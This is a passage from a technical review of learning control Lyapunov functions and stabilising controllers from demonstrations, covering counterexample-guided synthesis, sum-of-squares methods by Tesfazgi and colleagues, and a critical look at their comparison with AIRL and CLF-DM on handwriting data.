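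Verification took most of the time, including 43 of the 46 minutes for the two bicycles. Having the verifier return the worst violation instead of any violation halved the iterations on TORA to 36, but each search for a counterexample took longer, so the total time rose from 8 minutes to 14.

### How little the policy owes to the demonstrator

The forward-flight problem shows that the method can succeed without explaining the demonstrator's behaviour. With random queries, every run ended because no quadratic V was compatible with the inputs collected, so no quadratic function can certify the MPC's own closed loop. The search with counterexamples still found a valid quadratic CLF after four queries. This CLF certifies a different policy, and there must be states where it would rise under the MPC's input.

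The policy comes from V, not from the demonstrated inputs, even when V is compatible with the demonstrator. For example, for the system dx/dt = x + u, experts with gains of 1.05 and 10 both lead the learner to V = cx² with the same range of allowed c, and therefore to the same policy.

The simulations show similar differences. In hover, the new policy oscillated more than the MPC. In forward flight, it settled faster, but the MPC made better use of the aerodynamics. On the pendulum, the two behaved alike where the algorithm had queried the demonstrator and differed close to the target, where it had not. The new policy can also outperform the MPC. From one starting state, the MPC turned the bicycle too far and left the safe set, while the new policy stayed inside it.

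There is little reason to expect that an IRL user could learn about the expert's cost function from the certificate, because the search stops at the first valid CLF, whether or not it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. In these tests, the engineer had written the demonstrator's cost function, so there was no need to infer it. The benefit was a policy that required less computation than the demonstrator and came with a proof of stability.

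Using a person as the demonstrator would be harder. The verifier may select a state whose velocities a person cannot easily set up, let alone respond to. People also make mistakes, and they may handle two nearby states with different strategies, so that no single CLF is compatible with both responses. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan leave noisy or erroneous demonstrators to future work.

### Finding a CLF without demonstrations

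If demonstrations only speed up the search, a better search might not need them. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* alternates between a learner that guesses a candidate function from finitely many points and a verifier that checks it over the whole domain. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) credits the method to Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who developed it for computer programs. Several recent methods apply it to neural networks, and others build part of the certificate into the network so there is less to check.

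In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) train a CLF, V, and a policy together for a known plant, without demonstrations. As in the flow-matching method of Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, V is the squared distance from the target after a neural network has mapped the states to another space. This network can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits, so V has no minimum except at the target. The policy is a stabilising linear policy, plus a correction similar to Sontag's formula wherever the linear policy does not make V fall fast enough.

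Training reduces the gap, at sampled states, between the closed loop and a *surrogate*, a copy of it altered just enough to make V fall at the required rate. The surrogate is therefore stable by construction. The policy is almost linear close to the target, which lets Pauli and Barreau prove local stability. Global stability follows if the gap is small enough at every state further out. They did not prove this condition but checked it on a grid, where V failed to fall only near the target.

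Pauli and Barreau tested the method on two plants with two states each. On a plant with a destabilising cubic term, the linear policy converged from 8 of 24 starting states and the learned policy from all 24. On the Van der Pol oscillator, one version of the learned policy settled in 6 seconds but used inputs as large as 8,614. A version with a less strict decrease condition took 12.6 seconds and kept its inputs below 29. They leave input limits to future work, whereas the CLF for TORA had to satisfy an input limit of 1.5.

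Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *PolarNet* that training V and the policy together can also stall when V has a flat point away from the target. If the policy holds the state there, V does not rise, so a training loss that penalises only increases in V is zero even though the state never reaches the target. Their network rules out such points by construction.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) report that training the policy and the Lyapunov function V together from random weights often fails, so they first train the policy to imitate the optimal linear policy for the linearised plant. This is behaviour cloning with an expert that can be computed from the plant model. They then train V and the policy on counterexamples and verify the result with mixed-integer optimisation. The verification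 leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, so it does not prove convergence to the target.

Verification remains the bottleneck, as it was in 2018. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster checks on graphics processors for six systems, but the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

A language model can also take the learner's place. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, the policy. Automatic solvers then check each condition. If they run out of time or give no definite answer, the language model tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model for its next proposal. The method verified certificates for 81 of 105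 stability and safety problems, about 17 percentage points more than a single proposal without feedback. For 22 of the 81 certificates, the solvers alone could not complete the proof.

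## Inferring a control Lyapunov function in place of a cost

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's search accepts the first valid CLF it finds. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021) look for the CLF whose policy best reproduces a fixed set of recordings. They present this as a form of IRL in which the learner infers a CLF in place of a value function, without solving for an optimal policy. In 2024, Tesfazgi and colleagues published a second version, for continuous time, that aims to prove convergence to the target itself and not just to a region around it.

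Both versions use the equations of the real plant, so their policies give its actual inputs and not planned velocities.

### Assumptions about the expert and the plant

As in IRL, the expert minimises a cost, but with random errors in the inputs. The methods also assume the following:

- **The learner knows the plant**, meaning f and g. Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that when a person works with a robot, engineers can identify the robot's model beforehand, or use a low-level controller to make the robot behave like a model of their choice.
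- **There is one target.** Longer tasks have to be split into movements with one target each.
- **The noise vanishes at the target.** The covariance Σ(x) of the input errors depends on the state, and it shrinks to zero at the target. The learner knows Σ or estimates it from data.
- **The expert stabilises the plant**, despite the noise.

If the noise did not vanish at the target, random errors would keep knocking the state away from it, and no policy could make the state converge. The assumption suits someone who slows down and takes more care near the cup, but it is less accurate for someone whose hand trembles while holding still.

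The 2021 version works in discrete time on a bounded region, and its expert discounts future costs by a factor γ < 1 per step. Discounting conflicts with the stability condition because the value function of a discounted cost can rise even when the expert stabilises the plant. For example, consider a plant that moves from (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) without control, where control effort is penalised so heavily that the expert applies none. The plant still reaches the target within two steps from anywhere. If the state cost is |x|² per step, the remaining cost is 1 + 4γ at (0, 1) and 4 at the next state, (2, 0). The remaining cost therefore rises on that step when γ is below 0.75, so a learner that only considers functions that fall at every step excludes the true value function. The 2024 version avoids this by not discounting.

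In exchange, the 2024 version requires f and g to be polynomials. The equations of a jointed arm contain sines and cosines, so the proof would cover only a polynomial approximation of them, as it did for TORA. The target must also be an equilibrium when the input is zero. For an arm that gravity pulls down, one can meet this condition by defining the input as the difference between the applied torque and the torque that holds the arm at the cup.

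### The likelihood of a recorded movement

Suppose for now that some function V determines the policy π. In discrete time, the expert's next state is

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(x_{t−1})(π(x_{t−1}) + noise)

If the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ, then x_t is also normally distributed. Its mean is the noise-free next state, and its covariance is gΣgᵀ. Write e_t for the difference between the recorded x_t and that mean. The log probability of the recorded transition is then

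−½ e_tᵀ(gΣgᵀ)⁻¹e_t + a constant that does not depend on V

Each state depends only on the one before it, and the demonstrations are independent of each other. The log probability of all the recordings is therefore the sum of these terms over all transitions. Bayes' rule adds the log of a prior probability for V, which acts as a penalty on complicated functions. The most probable V minimises

Σ e_tᵀ(gΣgᵀ)⁻¹e_t + penalty(V)

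up to a constant that the penalty can absorb. In continuous time, the mean is approximately x_{t−1} + Δt(f + gπ), where Δt is the time between samples, and the rest is the same.

The learner needs only the recorded states, because the plant model shows which input explains each change of state. If g is invertible and û_t is that input, the sum becomes

Σ (û_t − π)ᵀΣ⁻¹(û_t − π)

This is behaviour cloning with more weight on the states where the expert is consistent. It differs from plain cloning in the set of policies the learner may choose from.

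The weights can become very large near the target, because the noise vanishes there. In a simulation by Tesfazgi and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation proportional to |x|², so an error at distance 0.1 from the target counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error at distance 1.

There is also a restriction that neither version of the method lists among its assumptions. The matrix gΣgᵀ has an inverse only if the plant has at least as many independent inputs as states. A cart with a motor has one input and two states, position and velocity, and the noise reaches the position only through the velocity. For such a plant, the learner would have to score only the errors in velocity. (Both papers print gᵀΣg, whose dimensions fit only when the numbers of inputs and states are equal.)

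### A formula in place of the inner control problem

The learner must know the policy to compute e_t. Because it infers V rather than a cost, it can get the policy from a formula without solving IRL's inner control problem.

In continuous time, the formula could be that of the optimal policy, −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V. But a V fitted to a few recordings is rarely the exact value function, and the resulting policy may fail to stabilise the plant. The 2024 version therefore uses

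π(x) = −λ(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

with a positive factor λ(x) that the learner can raise where the input is too weak.

Discrete time is harder. The optimal input minimises the cost of the current step plus γV(f(x) + g(x)u), which requires a search at every state and knowledge of the very cost that is missing. Tesfazgi and colleagues replace this with a formula by Andrea Bacciotti and A. Biglio:

π(x) = −β g(x)ᵀ∇V(f(x))

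Here f(x) is the state the plant would reach with no input, and the policy moves the state from there in a direction that decreases V. The engineer chooses the constant β.

With such a formula, the scale of V matters. Suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = 1.25x_t + u_t, with V = cx² and β = 0.2. The formula then gives the policy u = −0.5cx, so an expert with gain −0.5 corresponds to c = 1. The closed loop multiplies the state by 1.25 − 0.5c at each step, which is stable only if c is between 0.5 and 4.5. If c is too small, the input is too weak to stabilize the plant, and if c is too large, the state overshoots by more each time. But cx² is a CLF for every positive c, because *some* input always lowers it. Both versions therefore require V to decrease under the input the formula gives.

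A learned function can also yield a policy through optimisation rather than a formula. According to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), Mittal and colleagues learned a Lyapunov function from suboptimal demonstrations and used it as the final cost in a controller that plans one step ahead. The controller still has to solve an optimisation problem at each step, but a small one.

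The saving in computation may not be the main attraction. Tesfazgi and colleagues criticise IRL in the preprint's abstract for both its computational demands and its lack of guarantees, but in the journal version's abstract they mention only the lack of guarantees.

### The 2021 version: a kernel expansion checked on a grid

Tesfazgi and colleagues first ask whether policies of this form are flexible enough to match an expert. They prove in Theorem 1 that some V reproduces every recorded transition if the recordings of a stabilising expert are noise-free and the plant's f maps different states to different states. Each recorded input prescribes a gradient for V at the point f(x_t). These points are all different, and a smooth function can have any prescribed gradients at finitely many different points.

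This V need not be a CLF. For example, if an expert applies u = 0.05x to the plant x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t, the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.95 at each step. The state still converges, but more slowly than it would without control. The formula matches this expert only if βV′(0.9x) = −0.05x at every state. V is then a negative multiple of x² plus a constant, so it peaks at the target and increases as the state converges.

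So no CLF reproduces this expert everywhere. With finitely many recordings, V could generally increase away from the target and dip slightly at each f(x_t), but its policy would follow the expert only at the recorded states. An expert minimising a meaningful cost would not push this way, because it wastes effort and delays arrival, but the theorem assumes only that the expert stabilises the plant.

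The learner represents V as a *kernel expansion*:

V(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + α_M k(x_M, x)

The kernel k(x_i, x), often a bell-shaped function centred on x_i, measures how similar x is to x_i. The centres x_i are the recorded states and the points of a grid, and the learner adjusts the coefficients α. With suitable kernels and enough centres, such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the engineer does not have to guess the shape of V in advance.

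Tesfazgi and colleagues derive this form from a representer theorem, which would make it the best choice. The usual theorem applies when the fit depends only on the values of V at the centres. Here the fit depends on the gradient of V at f(x_t), so a function outside the family may fit better. Using this form can therefore reduce accuracy, but it does not affect the stability condition.

That condition has to hold at infinitely many states, and a computer can check only finitely many. The learner therefore checks a stricter condition on the grid. Let ΔV(x) be the expected change of V in one step from x, and let ξ be the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest grid point. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant* of ΔV, which means that ΔV differs by at most Ld between states a distance d apart. The learner requires

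ΔV(x̂) < −Lξ

at every grid point x̂ except the one where V is lowest. Moving from a grid point to any state nearest to it can raise ΔV by at most Lξ, so ΔV is still negative there.

Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper states that a V found this way falls in expectation everywhere outside a ball of radius ξ around the target. Since ΔV is zero at the target, it can't be below −Lξ inside the ball. The policy therefore brings the state to a neighbourhood of the target, but not necessarily to the target itself. V may rise inside the ball, so the state can leave the ball and may move around in a somewhat larger set.

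The tightened condition can rule out every quadratic V, even when the true value function is quadratic. This happens in a linear-plant test by Tesfazgi and colleagues, if the closed loop is also linear. Their grid has spacing 1 on the square from −5 to 5 in each coordinate, so ξ is about 0.71. For a quadratic V, if ΔV is −m at (1, 0), it is −ms² at (s, 0), and its slope at (5, 0) is 10m in size. L is then at least 10m, so the condition at (1, 0) requires −m to be below −7.1m, which is impossible for positive m. A uniformly finer grid doesn't help with the points next to the target.

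They suggest using local Lipschitz constants and a finer grid where needed. Near the target the slope of ΔV is small, so local constants make the condition much easier to satisfy. The condition can still fail at the grid points right next to the target, and one would then have to accept a slightly larger ball.

The proof also assumes that the state never leaves the bounded region. V then need not be positive, because a continuous function that falls everywhere except at the target must have its minimum there. If the state can leave, a falling V does not guarantee convergence. On x_{t+1} = 1.25x_t, for example, V = −x² falls at every step while the state diverges. The optimisation does not force the learned policy to keep the state in the region, so the engineer has to check this separately.

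Finally, the problem is not convex, because V appears in the policy that determines where V is evaluated next. A solver may therefore stop at a local optimum.

Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that if the learned policy agrees with the expert's on the data, a V that passes all this has contours similar to those of the expert's value function V*. This is only roughly true, even for a perfect fit. For example, the plant x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t in the plane, with the undiscounted cost 8.1x₁² + 0.5x₂² + |u|², has the value function 9x₁² + x₂² and the optimal input (−0.9x₁, −0.5x₂). The formula reproduces this input at every state with V proportional to 0.9x₁² + 0.5x₂², whose contours are much rounder than those of V*.

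This is because the optimal input follows the gradient of V* at the next state, while the formula uses the gradient at the state the plant would reach without any input. These states are close when control effort is heavily penalized, as in the linear test, so the difference there is small.

### Sums of squares

A grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 11 points per axis, it has 121 points for two variables and about 1.8 million for six. The 2024 version replaces the grid with an algebraic proof that covers all states.

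The proof rests on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. As Packard (2010), in *Help on SOS*, explains, a polynomial p(x) of degree 2d is a *sum of squares* (SOS) exactly when one can write it as

p(x) = z(x)ᵀHz(x)

where z(x) lists all monomials up to degree d and H is a positive semidefinite matrix. The matrix H is often not unique, and this makes it possible to search for one. For p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1 and z = (1, x, x²), the candidates are

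H = [1, 0, −s ; 0, 2s − 1, 0 ; −s, 0, 1]

Every s gives the same polynomial, because the terms in s cancel. H is positive semidefinite when s is between ½ and 1. Setting s = 1 gives p(x) = (x² − 1)² + x², which is never negative. Matching the coefficients of p gives linear equations for H, so finding a positive semidefinite H is a semidefinite program, the same type of convex problem that Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's verifier solves.

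If the coefficients of p are unknown but enter linearly, the program can solve for them and H together. A learner can therefore look for the polynomial that best fits the data among those with an SOS proof.

Some polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but aren't sums of squares. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a polynomial is negative anywhere. Lyapunov's conditions also require strict inequalities away from the target, so Tesfazgi and colleagues subtract a small polynomial μ(x), such as 0.001|x|², and require the remainder to be a sum of squares.

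The technique can also be used to recover a cost. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) does this from noisy demonstrations on nonlinear plants, using a convex sum-of-squares (SOS) program.

### The 2024 version: fitting V, then λ

Tesfazgi and colleagues represent V and λ as polynomials with unknown coefficients. When either polynomial is fixed, the policy −λR⁻¹gᵀ∇V is linear in the coefficients of the other, so the sum of squared errors is convex in those coefficients.

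The difficulty is the requirement that V fall. In terms of the drift a = ∇Vᵀf and the leverage b = ∇VᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V, the condition is that

λb − a − μ is SOS

Here a is linear in the coefficients of V, but b is quadratic in them, so the set of coefficients for which V decreases may not be convex. Tesfazgi and colleagues show this for dx/dt = x + u with V = cx² and λ = ½. V decreases when 2c² > 2c, which holds for c < 0 and for c > 1, but the average of a c from each range can lie between 0 and 1.

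This example doesn't quite settle the matter, because V must also be positive. That leaves only c > 1, which is a convex set. Two state variables are enough to make the full problem non-convex. Consider a frictionless cart with position x₁, velocity x₂ and a motor:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

With R = 1 and λ = ½, each of the following functions is positive away from the target and falls under its own policy:

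- V = 0.1x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.4x₂²
- V = 0.9x₁² + 0.6x₁x₂ + 0.9x₂²

Their average is 0.5x₁² + 0.4x₁x₂ + 0.65x₂². At the state (3, 1), its policy gives u = −1.25, and the average rises at a rate of 0.275.

Tesfazgi and colleagues avoid this constraint while they fit V, and impose it only when they fit λ:

1. Start with V₀ = |x|² and a fixed λ, such as ½.
2. Find the V that best fits the recordings, subject to two conditions: V − μ and ∇V₀·∇V − μ must be SOS.
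3. Put the new V in place of V₀ and repeat step 2 a few times. Keep the V with the best fit.
4. Hold V fixed and find the λ that best fits the recordings, subject to λ and λb − a − μ being SOS.

The second condition in step 2 ensures that the gradient of V is zero only at the target. A zero gradient anywhere else would make the policy's input zero, whatever the value of λ. Requiring a non-zero gradient directly would again give a quadratic constraint. The condition in step 2 is linear in V because V₀ is known, and it keeps the gradient of V within 90 degrees of the gradient of V₀ at every state.

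On the first pass, ∇V₀ points directly away from the target, so V must rise along every straight line from the target. The energy functions of CLF-DM have the same restriction. Later passes relax it, since each can turn the gradient further, by less than 90 degrees. If the plant has no drift and the expert first backs directly away from the target, the gradient there must point towards the target. This is a turn of 180 degrees, so the learner can match the behaviour on the third pass at the earliest.

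The scalar plant dx/dt = x + u illustrates the effect of the final step. With V = cx² and λ = ½, the policy is u = −cx. If the recordings come from the expert with gain 1.5, fitting V gives V = 1.5x², which already decreases with λ = ½. If noise makes 0.98 the best-fitting gain, as in the clone that let the state diverge, fitting V gives V = 0.98x². The policy is then u = −1.96λx, and V decreases only if λ exceeds about 0.51. The final step raises λ just above this value, which raises the gain to just above 1.

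More complicated movements may require a much more complex λ. In their tests on handwriting, Tesfazgi and colleagues use a V of degree 8 and a λ of degree 16. In two dimensions, V has 42 coefficients, excluding the constant and linear terms, while λ can have up to 153.

Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper states that if the plant satisfies the assumptions, solving the two programs in sequence gives a policy that makes the target asymptotically stable, with V as its Lyapunov function. If μ is a multiple of |x|², V grows without bound as |x| increases, and the stability is global. The condition does not include the expert's noise, so the proof covers a machine that applies the policy exactly.

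### When no λ is large enough

Theorem 2 depends on the final program having a solution. In the preprint, Tesfazgi and colleagues derive this from Lemma 4. According to the lemma, a large enough λ always exists if, everywhere except at the target, V is positive and has a non-zero gradient, and the drift lowers V wherever g(x) = 0. They argue that b is positive where g(x) is not zero, so raising λ eventually makes λb larger than a.

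But b can be zero when neither g nor ∇V is. It is zero wherever the gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which the inputs can push. Take the frictionless cart again, with

V = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²

This function is positive and has a non-zero gradient everywhere except at the target, and g = (0, 1) is never zero, so it meets every condition of the lemma. The motor acts on V through ∂V/∂x₂ = 2x₂ − x₁, which is zero along the line x₁ = 2x₂. On that line V changes at the rate

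(2x₁ − x₂)x₂ = 3x₂²

At (2, 1), for example, V rises at the rate 3 whatever the motor does, so no λ works.

Fitting V can return this function. For V₀ = |x|², the product ∇V₀·∇V = 4(x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²) is positive, so the function passes both conditions of step 2. The program for λ then has no solution, and the algorithm ends without a policy. It never returns a false certificate, because any λ the program returns comes with an SOS proof that V decreases. Only the existence claim in Lemma 4 and the part of Theorem 2 that relies on it fail.

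Changing the sign of the cross term gives V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which is a CLF for the cart. With λ = 1, its rate of change is −(x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The difficulty therefore comes from the conditions in step 2, not from the plant, because those conditions do not distinguish a function that works from one that doesn't.

Good recordings would usually settle the sign of the cross term, but they may leave other coefficients open. Suppose an expert drives the cart with u = −x₁ − 2x₂. With λ = ½, every function of the form

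V = Ax₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

reproduces this expert exactly, because A does not appear in ∂V/∂x₂. V is positive when A exceeds ½. If A = 1, V falls with λ = ½, and the algorithm can return the expert's own policy. However, the penalty on large coefficients favours the smallest A that the conditions allow.

If this gives A = 0.51, V decreases near the target only when λ is above about 1.63 there. The learner must then more than triple the input, even though it had already found the expert's policy, which is stable. The first program set A without using the decrease condition, and the second program can't change A.

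Lemma 4 can be repaired for plants with at least as many independent inputs as states, provided V is at least a small multiple of |x|². The inputs can then push the state in every direction, so b is zero only where ∇V is zero. The simulated plant in the 2024 paper qualifies because each of its two states has its own input. Even so, the lemma would provide only a continuous λ. The algorithm needs a polynomial λ of a chosen degree with an SOS proof, so the engineer may have to raise the degree. A cart or a robot arm whose state includes velocities has fewer inputs than states. For these plants, fitting V would have to include the CLF condition itself, that V falls wherever b = 0, which is not convex in general.

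### Whether the learned policy is optimal for a cost

In Theorem 1, the other main result of the 2024 paper, Tesfazgi and colleagues prove that for any CLF, the policy minimises a meaningful cost if λ comes from Freeman and Primbs's formula with the expert's own state cost under the square root. If V also has the same contours as the expert's value function, this cost keeps the expert's balance between state and effort.

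The expert's state cost is unknown, so the algorithm cannot use this λ. Instead, it fits λ to the recordings and enforces only λb > a. The fitted λ may also satisfy the stricter condition for optimality, λb > 2a, but the algorithm does not ensure this.

The stricter condition fails for the expert with gain 1.5 on dx/dt = x + u. The algorithm returns V = 1.5x² and λ = ½, which reproduce the expert exactly, and λb = 4.5x² lies between a = 3x² and 2a = 6x². The learned policy and certificate are both correct, but the policy does not minimise any meaningful cost with separate terms for state and effort.

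An engineer who wants the optimality result can get it by requiring λb − 2a − μ, instead of λb − a − μ, to be SOS in the program for λ. With V fixed, this constraint is still linear in the coefficients of λ, so the program stays convex. V still decreases because λ and b are never negative. For the expert with gain 1.5, the learner would then return a gain just above 2. This policy would no longer match the expert's exactly, but it would be optimal for some meaningful cost.

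## How certificate learning performed against inverse reinforcement learning

Tesfazgi and colleagues tested each version of their method on both an artificial expert with a known value function and recorded human movements. Only the 2024 paper includes a comparison with IRL.

### Recovering a known value function

The 2021 test used a linear plant with two states and an input for each:

next x₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + u₁

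next x₂ = 0.9x₂ + u₂

The expert minimised the total of x₁² + 0.5x₂² + 15|u|². The learner was trained on one noise-free step from each of 120 states, and its stability condition applied on an 11 by 11 grid. The contours of the learned V looked like those of the true value function where there were data, but elsewhere the learned V was not even roughly quadratic. Only the shape can be compared, because the constant β in the policy formula sets the scale of V.

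For the 2024 test, Tesfazgi and colleagues worked backwards. They chose the value function

V* = 0.1x₁² + 0.5x₂² + x₁x₂² + x₁⁴ + x₂⁴

and solved the HJB equation for a drift f that makes it optimal, which is easy because the equation is linear in f. Left alone, the resulting plant returns to the target from nearby, but on the x₁ axis it diverges from any point beyond about 0.74. The learner searched polynomials of degree 8, although V* has only degree 4. It saw single steps from a grid of states, and the grid covered more of the square from −1 to 1 each time:

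- **A quarter of the square (49 points).** The contours of V matched those of V* in that quarter but not elsewhere.
- **Half of the square (98 points).** The match improved and extended over that half.
- **The whole square.** The contours matched everywhere, apart from small deviations.

All three policies stabilised the plant globally, because the sum-of-squares proof also covers states without data. V therefore guarantees convergence even away from the data, but its contours there do not indicate what the expert was minimising.

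The test conditions were favourable to certificate learning. The plant has an input for each state, so the learner can recover the expert's input from every observed step. If the learner also uses the expert's effort weight, the input gives the gradient of V* at that state, up to a constant factor. Fitting V is then much like reconstructing a surface from its slope at every grid point. The noise was only about a thousandth the size of the input. V* also rises along every straight line from the target, so the restriction on the algorithm's first pass did not exclude it. A cart with one motor would be a harder test, because its input shows only how V changes with velocity.

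### A human task with 44 data points

In the 2021 human task, a person moved to a target in the corner of a square while avoiding high-penalty rectangles. The learner received four trajectories with 11 samples each. The assumed plant's drift pulls the state towards the middle over most of the square, so the policy has to work against it. In the plotted results, the policy reached the target along routes similar to the person's.

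Tesfazgi and colleagues conclude that the system is asymptotically stable, but their theorem supports only a weaker claim. With a 10 by 10 grid on a square of side 6, V may rise anywhere within about 0.47 of the target. The theorem also assumes the exact expected change in V, which they estimated by averaging five random samples.

Forty-four points is very little data for a nonlinear policy. But no other method was trained on the same points, so the test can't show whether they were enough because of the certificate.

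### The handwriting test

For the comparison with IRL, Tesfazgi and colleagues used all seven demonstrations of each of the 30 shapes in the LASA handwriting dataset. Pen recordings come without a plant, so they constructed one for each shape, with an unstable polynomial drift of degree 3 and an input for each coordinate.

The IRL baseline was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It repeats four steps:

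1. Run the current policy and record its states and inputs.
2. Train a neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell these records from the expert's.
3. Compute a reward from the discriminator's output, which is higher for behaviour that looks more like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy a little under this reward, using reinforcement learning.

The small improvement in step 4 replaces the full control problem that older IRL methods solve on every iteration. AIRL learns by trial and error, so it needs a plant or simulator but not the equations of motion.

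The other baseline was CLF-DM, the method by Khansari-Zadeh and Billard that learns a motion plan and corrects it with an energy function.

Tesfazgi and colleagues show the resulting movements for four shapes. The new method and CLF-DM reached the target on all four. AIRL diverged on the C-shape and settled at a false target on the Z-shape and the trapezoid. The averages over all 30 shapes are less one-sided (lower is better):

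| Measure | New method | AIRL | CLF-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) | 67 | 8 | 13 |
| Time-warping distance | 124 | 333 | 70 |
| Curve-mapping distance | 85.5 | 334.3 | 54.5 |

Mean squared error compares positions at the same moment, so it penalises a movement that follows the right path at the wrong speed. Dynamic time warping first pairs up the samples to allow for differences in speed, then adds up the distances between the paired samples. Curve mapping compares the geometry of the two curves.

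AIRL had by far the lowest squared error, about an eighth of the new method's. Tesfazgi and colleagues put more weight on the two geometric measures, on which their method clearly beat AIRL. They also report that, on fast movements, their method sometimes skips part of the shape and moves cautiously toward the target.

### AIRL's scores do not fit together

Time warping chooses the pairing of samples with the lowest total distance, so its result can't exceed the total from pairing each sample with its counterpart at the same moment. With 1,000 samples and a mean squared error of 0.008 per coordinate, that total is at most about 126, yet the reported average time-warping distance for AIRL is 333. On the C-shape, the limit is about 118 and the reported distance is 689. The other two methods' scores are within their limits.

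So the squared error and the time-warping distance for AIRL can't both have been computed from the same 1,000 samples on the same scale. Perhaps the AIRL trajectories continued after the demonstration ended, and only the geometric measures included the extra movement. In that case, AIRL copied the recorded movement closely but then failed to stop at the target, and its poor geometric scores mostly reflect the lack of a stability guarantee rather than poor imitation of the strokes.

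### CLF-DM did better than the new method

CLF-DM beat the new method on all three averages, with about a fifth of the new method's squared error. Tesfazgi and colleagues print CLF-DM's scores in grey because it produces only a motion plan, and the actual movement depends on the controller that tracks the plan. They show this by tracking its plan for the Z-shape with a weak feedback controller and a strong one, which produce very different movements.

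That is a serious objection for a real arm, where even a short lag can make a stable plan spiral outwards. It carries little weight for the plants in this test. They have as many inputs as states, and the new method requires f and g to be known anyway. An engineer with the same knowledge can apply

u = g(x)⁻¹(v(x) − f(x))

where v(x) is the planned velocity. The plant then moves exactly as planned, so it inherits the plan's stability and its scores. Cancelling the drift wastes effort where the drift helps, but for accurate handwriting on these plants, the figures favour CLF-DM.

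The four displayed shapes give a different impression because the new method did unusually well on them. Its squared error (× 10⁻³) averages 19 on those four and about 74 on the other 26. Its time-warping distance is slightly better than CLF-DM's on the displayed shapes (36 against 39) but much worse on the rest (about 138 against 75).

### An uneven comparison with IRL

The new method had the exact equations of the plant, while AIRL had to learn by trial and error. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the benefit of inferring a CLF instead of a cost from the benefit of knowing the plant. An IRL method that also used the equations would have allowed a better test. With only two state variables, it could have solved the inner control problem almost exactly on a grid. Tesfazgi and colleagues also give no running times, so the test provides no evidence that the new method saves computation.

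AIRL's results depend on random starting values, so Tesfazgi and colleagues trained it from five seeds and kept the run that tracked the demonstrations best, which helped AIRL in the comparison.

All the methods were scored on the same seven demonstrations they had learned from, so the averages measure how well each method fits its data, not how well it draws a shape from a new starting point. The 2019 paper *Teleoperator Imitation with Continuous-time Safety* instead fitted four demonstrations of each shape in the same dataset and tested on the other three.

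The handwriting test also left out what AIRL does best. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover rewards that remain useful when the plant changes, but the handwriting plants never changed, so a method could do well without learning anything transferable about the writer's goals. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. Retraining with AIRL's reward gave a new gait and a score of 130, compared with 316 for the true reward. A policy copied by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that does not recover a usable reward, scored −59 and failed to move forward. When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally.

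Tesfazgi and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method better encodes the demonstrator's preferences. Their evidence is a set of surface plots, in which the written shape is visible in the new method's V but hard to make out in AIRL's value function. Nobody knows what cost the demonstrators were minimising, if any, so the plots could not be checked against it. Some resemblance between V and the written shape is also built into the new method, because its policy follows the gradient of V.

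The invented drift makes the plots even harder to interpret. Suppose a hand moves straight to the target with velocity −x. If the plant has no drift, the input is −x, and with λ = ½ and R = I the learner infers V = x₁² + x₂². If the invented drift is (x₁, 0), the same movement requires the input (−2x₁, −x₂), and the learner infers V = 2x₁² + x₂². The contours change from circles to ellipses because of a drift the writer never felt, so the difference can't reflect the writer's preferences.

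### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the handwriting test or a test of a stronger IRL method on the same plants. One reason may be that the handwriting dataset belongs to a different line of research. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) describes it as the primary benchmark for policies based on dynamical systems. Researchers usually compare these policies with each other or with behaviour cloning. For example, *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation* (2024) uses SEDS and Diffusion Policy, a generative form of cloning, as its established baselines.

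The closest thing to a second comparison is an earlier paper, *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems through Imitation* (Abyaneh and Lin, 2023), which fitted a polynomial motion plan together with a polynomial Lyapunov function and compared the plan with GAIL and other methods. On eight handwriting shapes, the methods designed for stability were more accurate overall than GAIL and behaviour cloning, and some GAIL trajectories failed to converge. On three movements recorded with a remote-controlled robot arm, GAIL's squared error was 7 to 32 times that of the polynomial plan.

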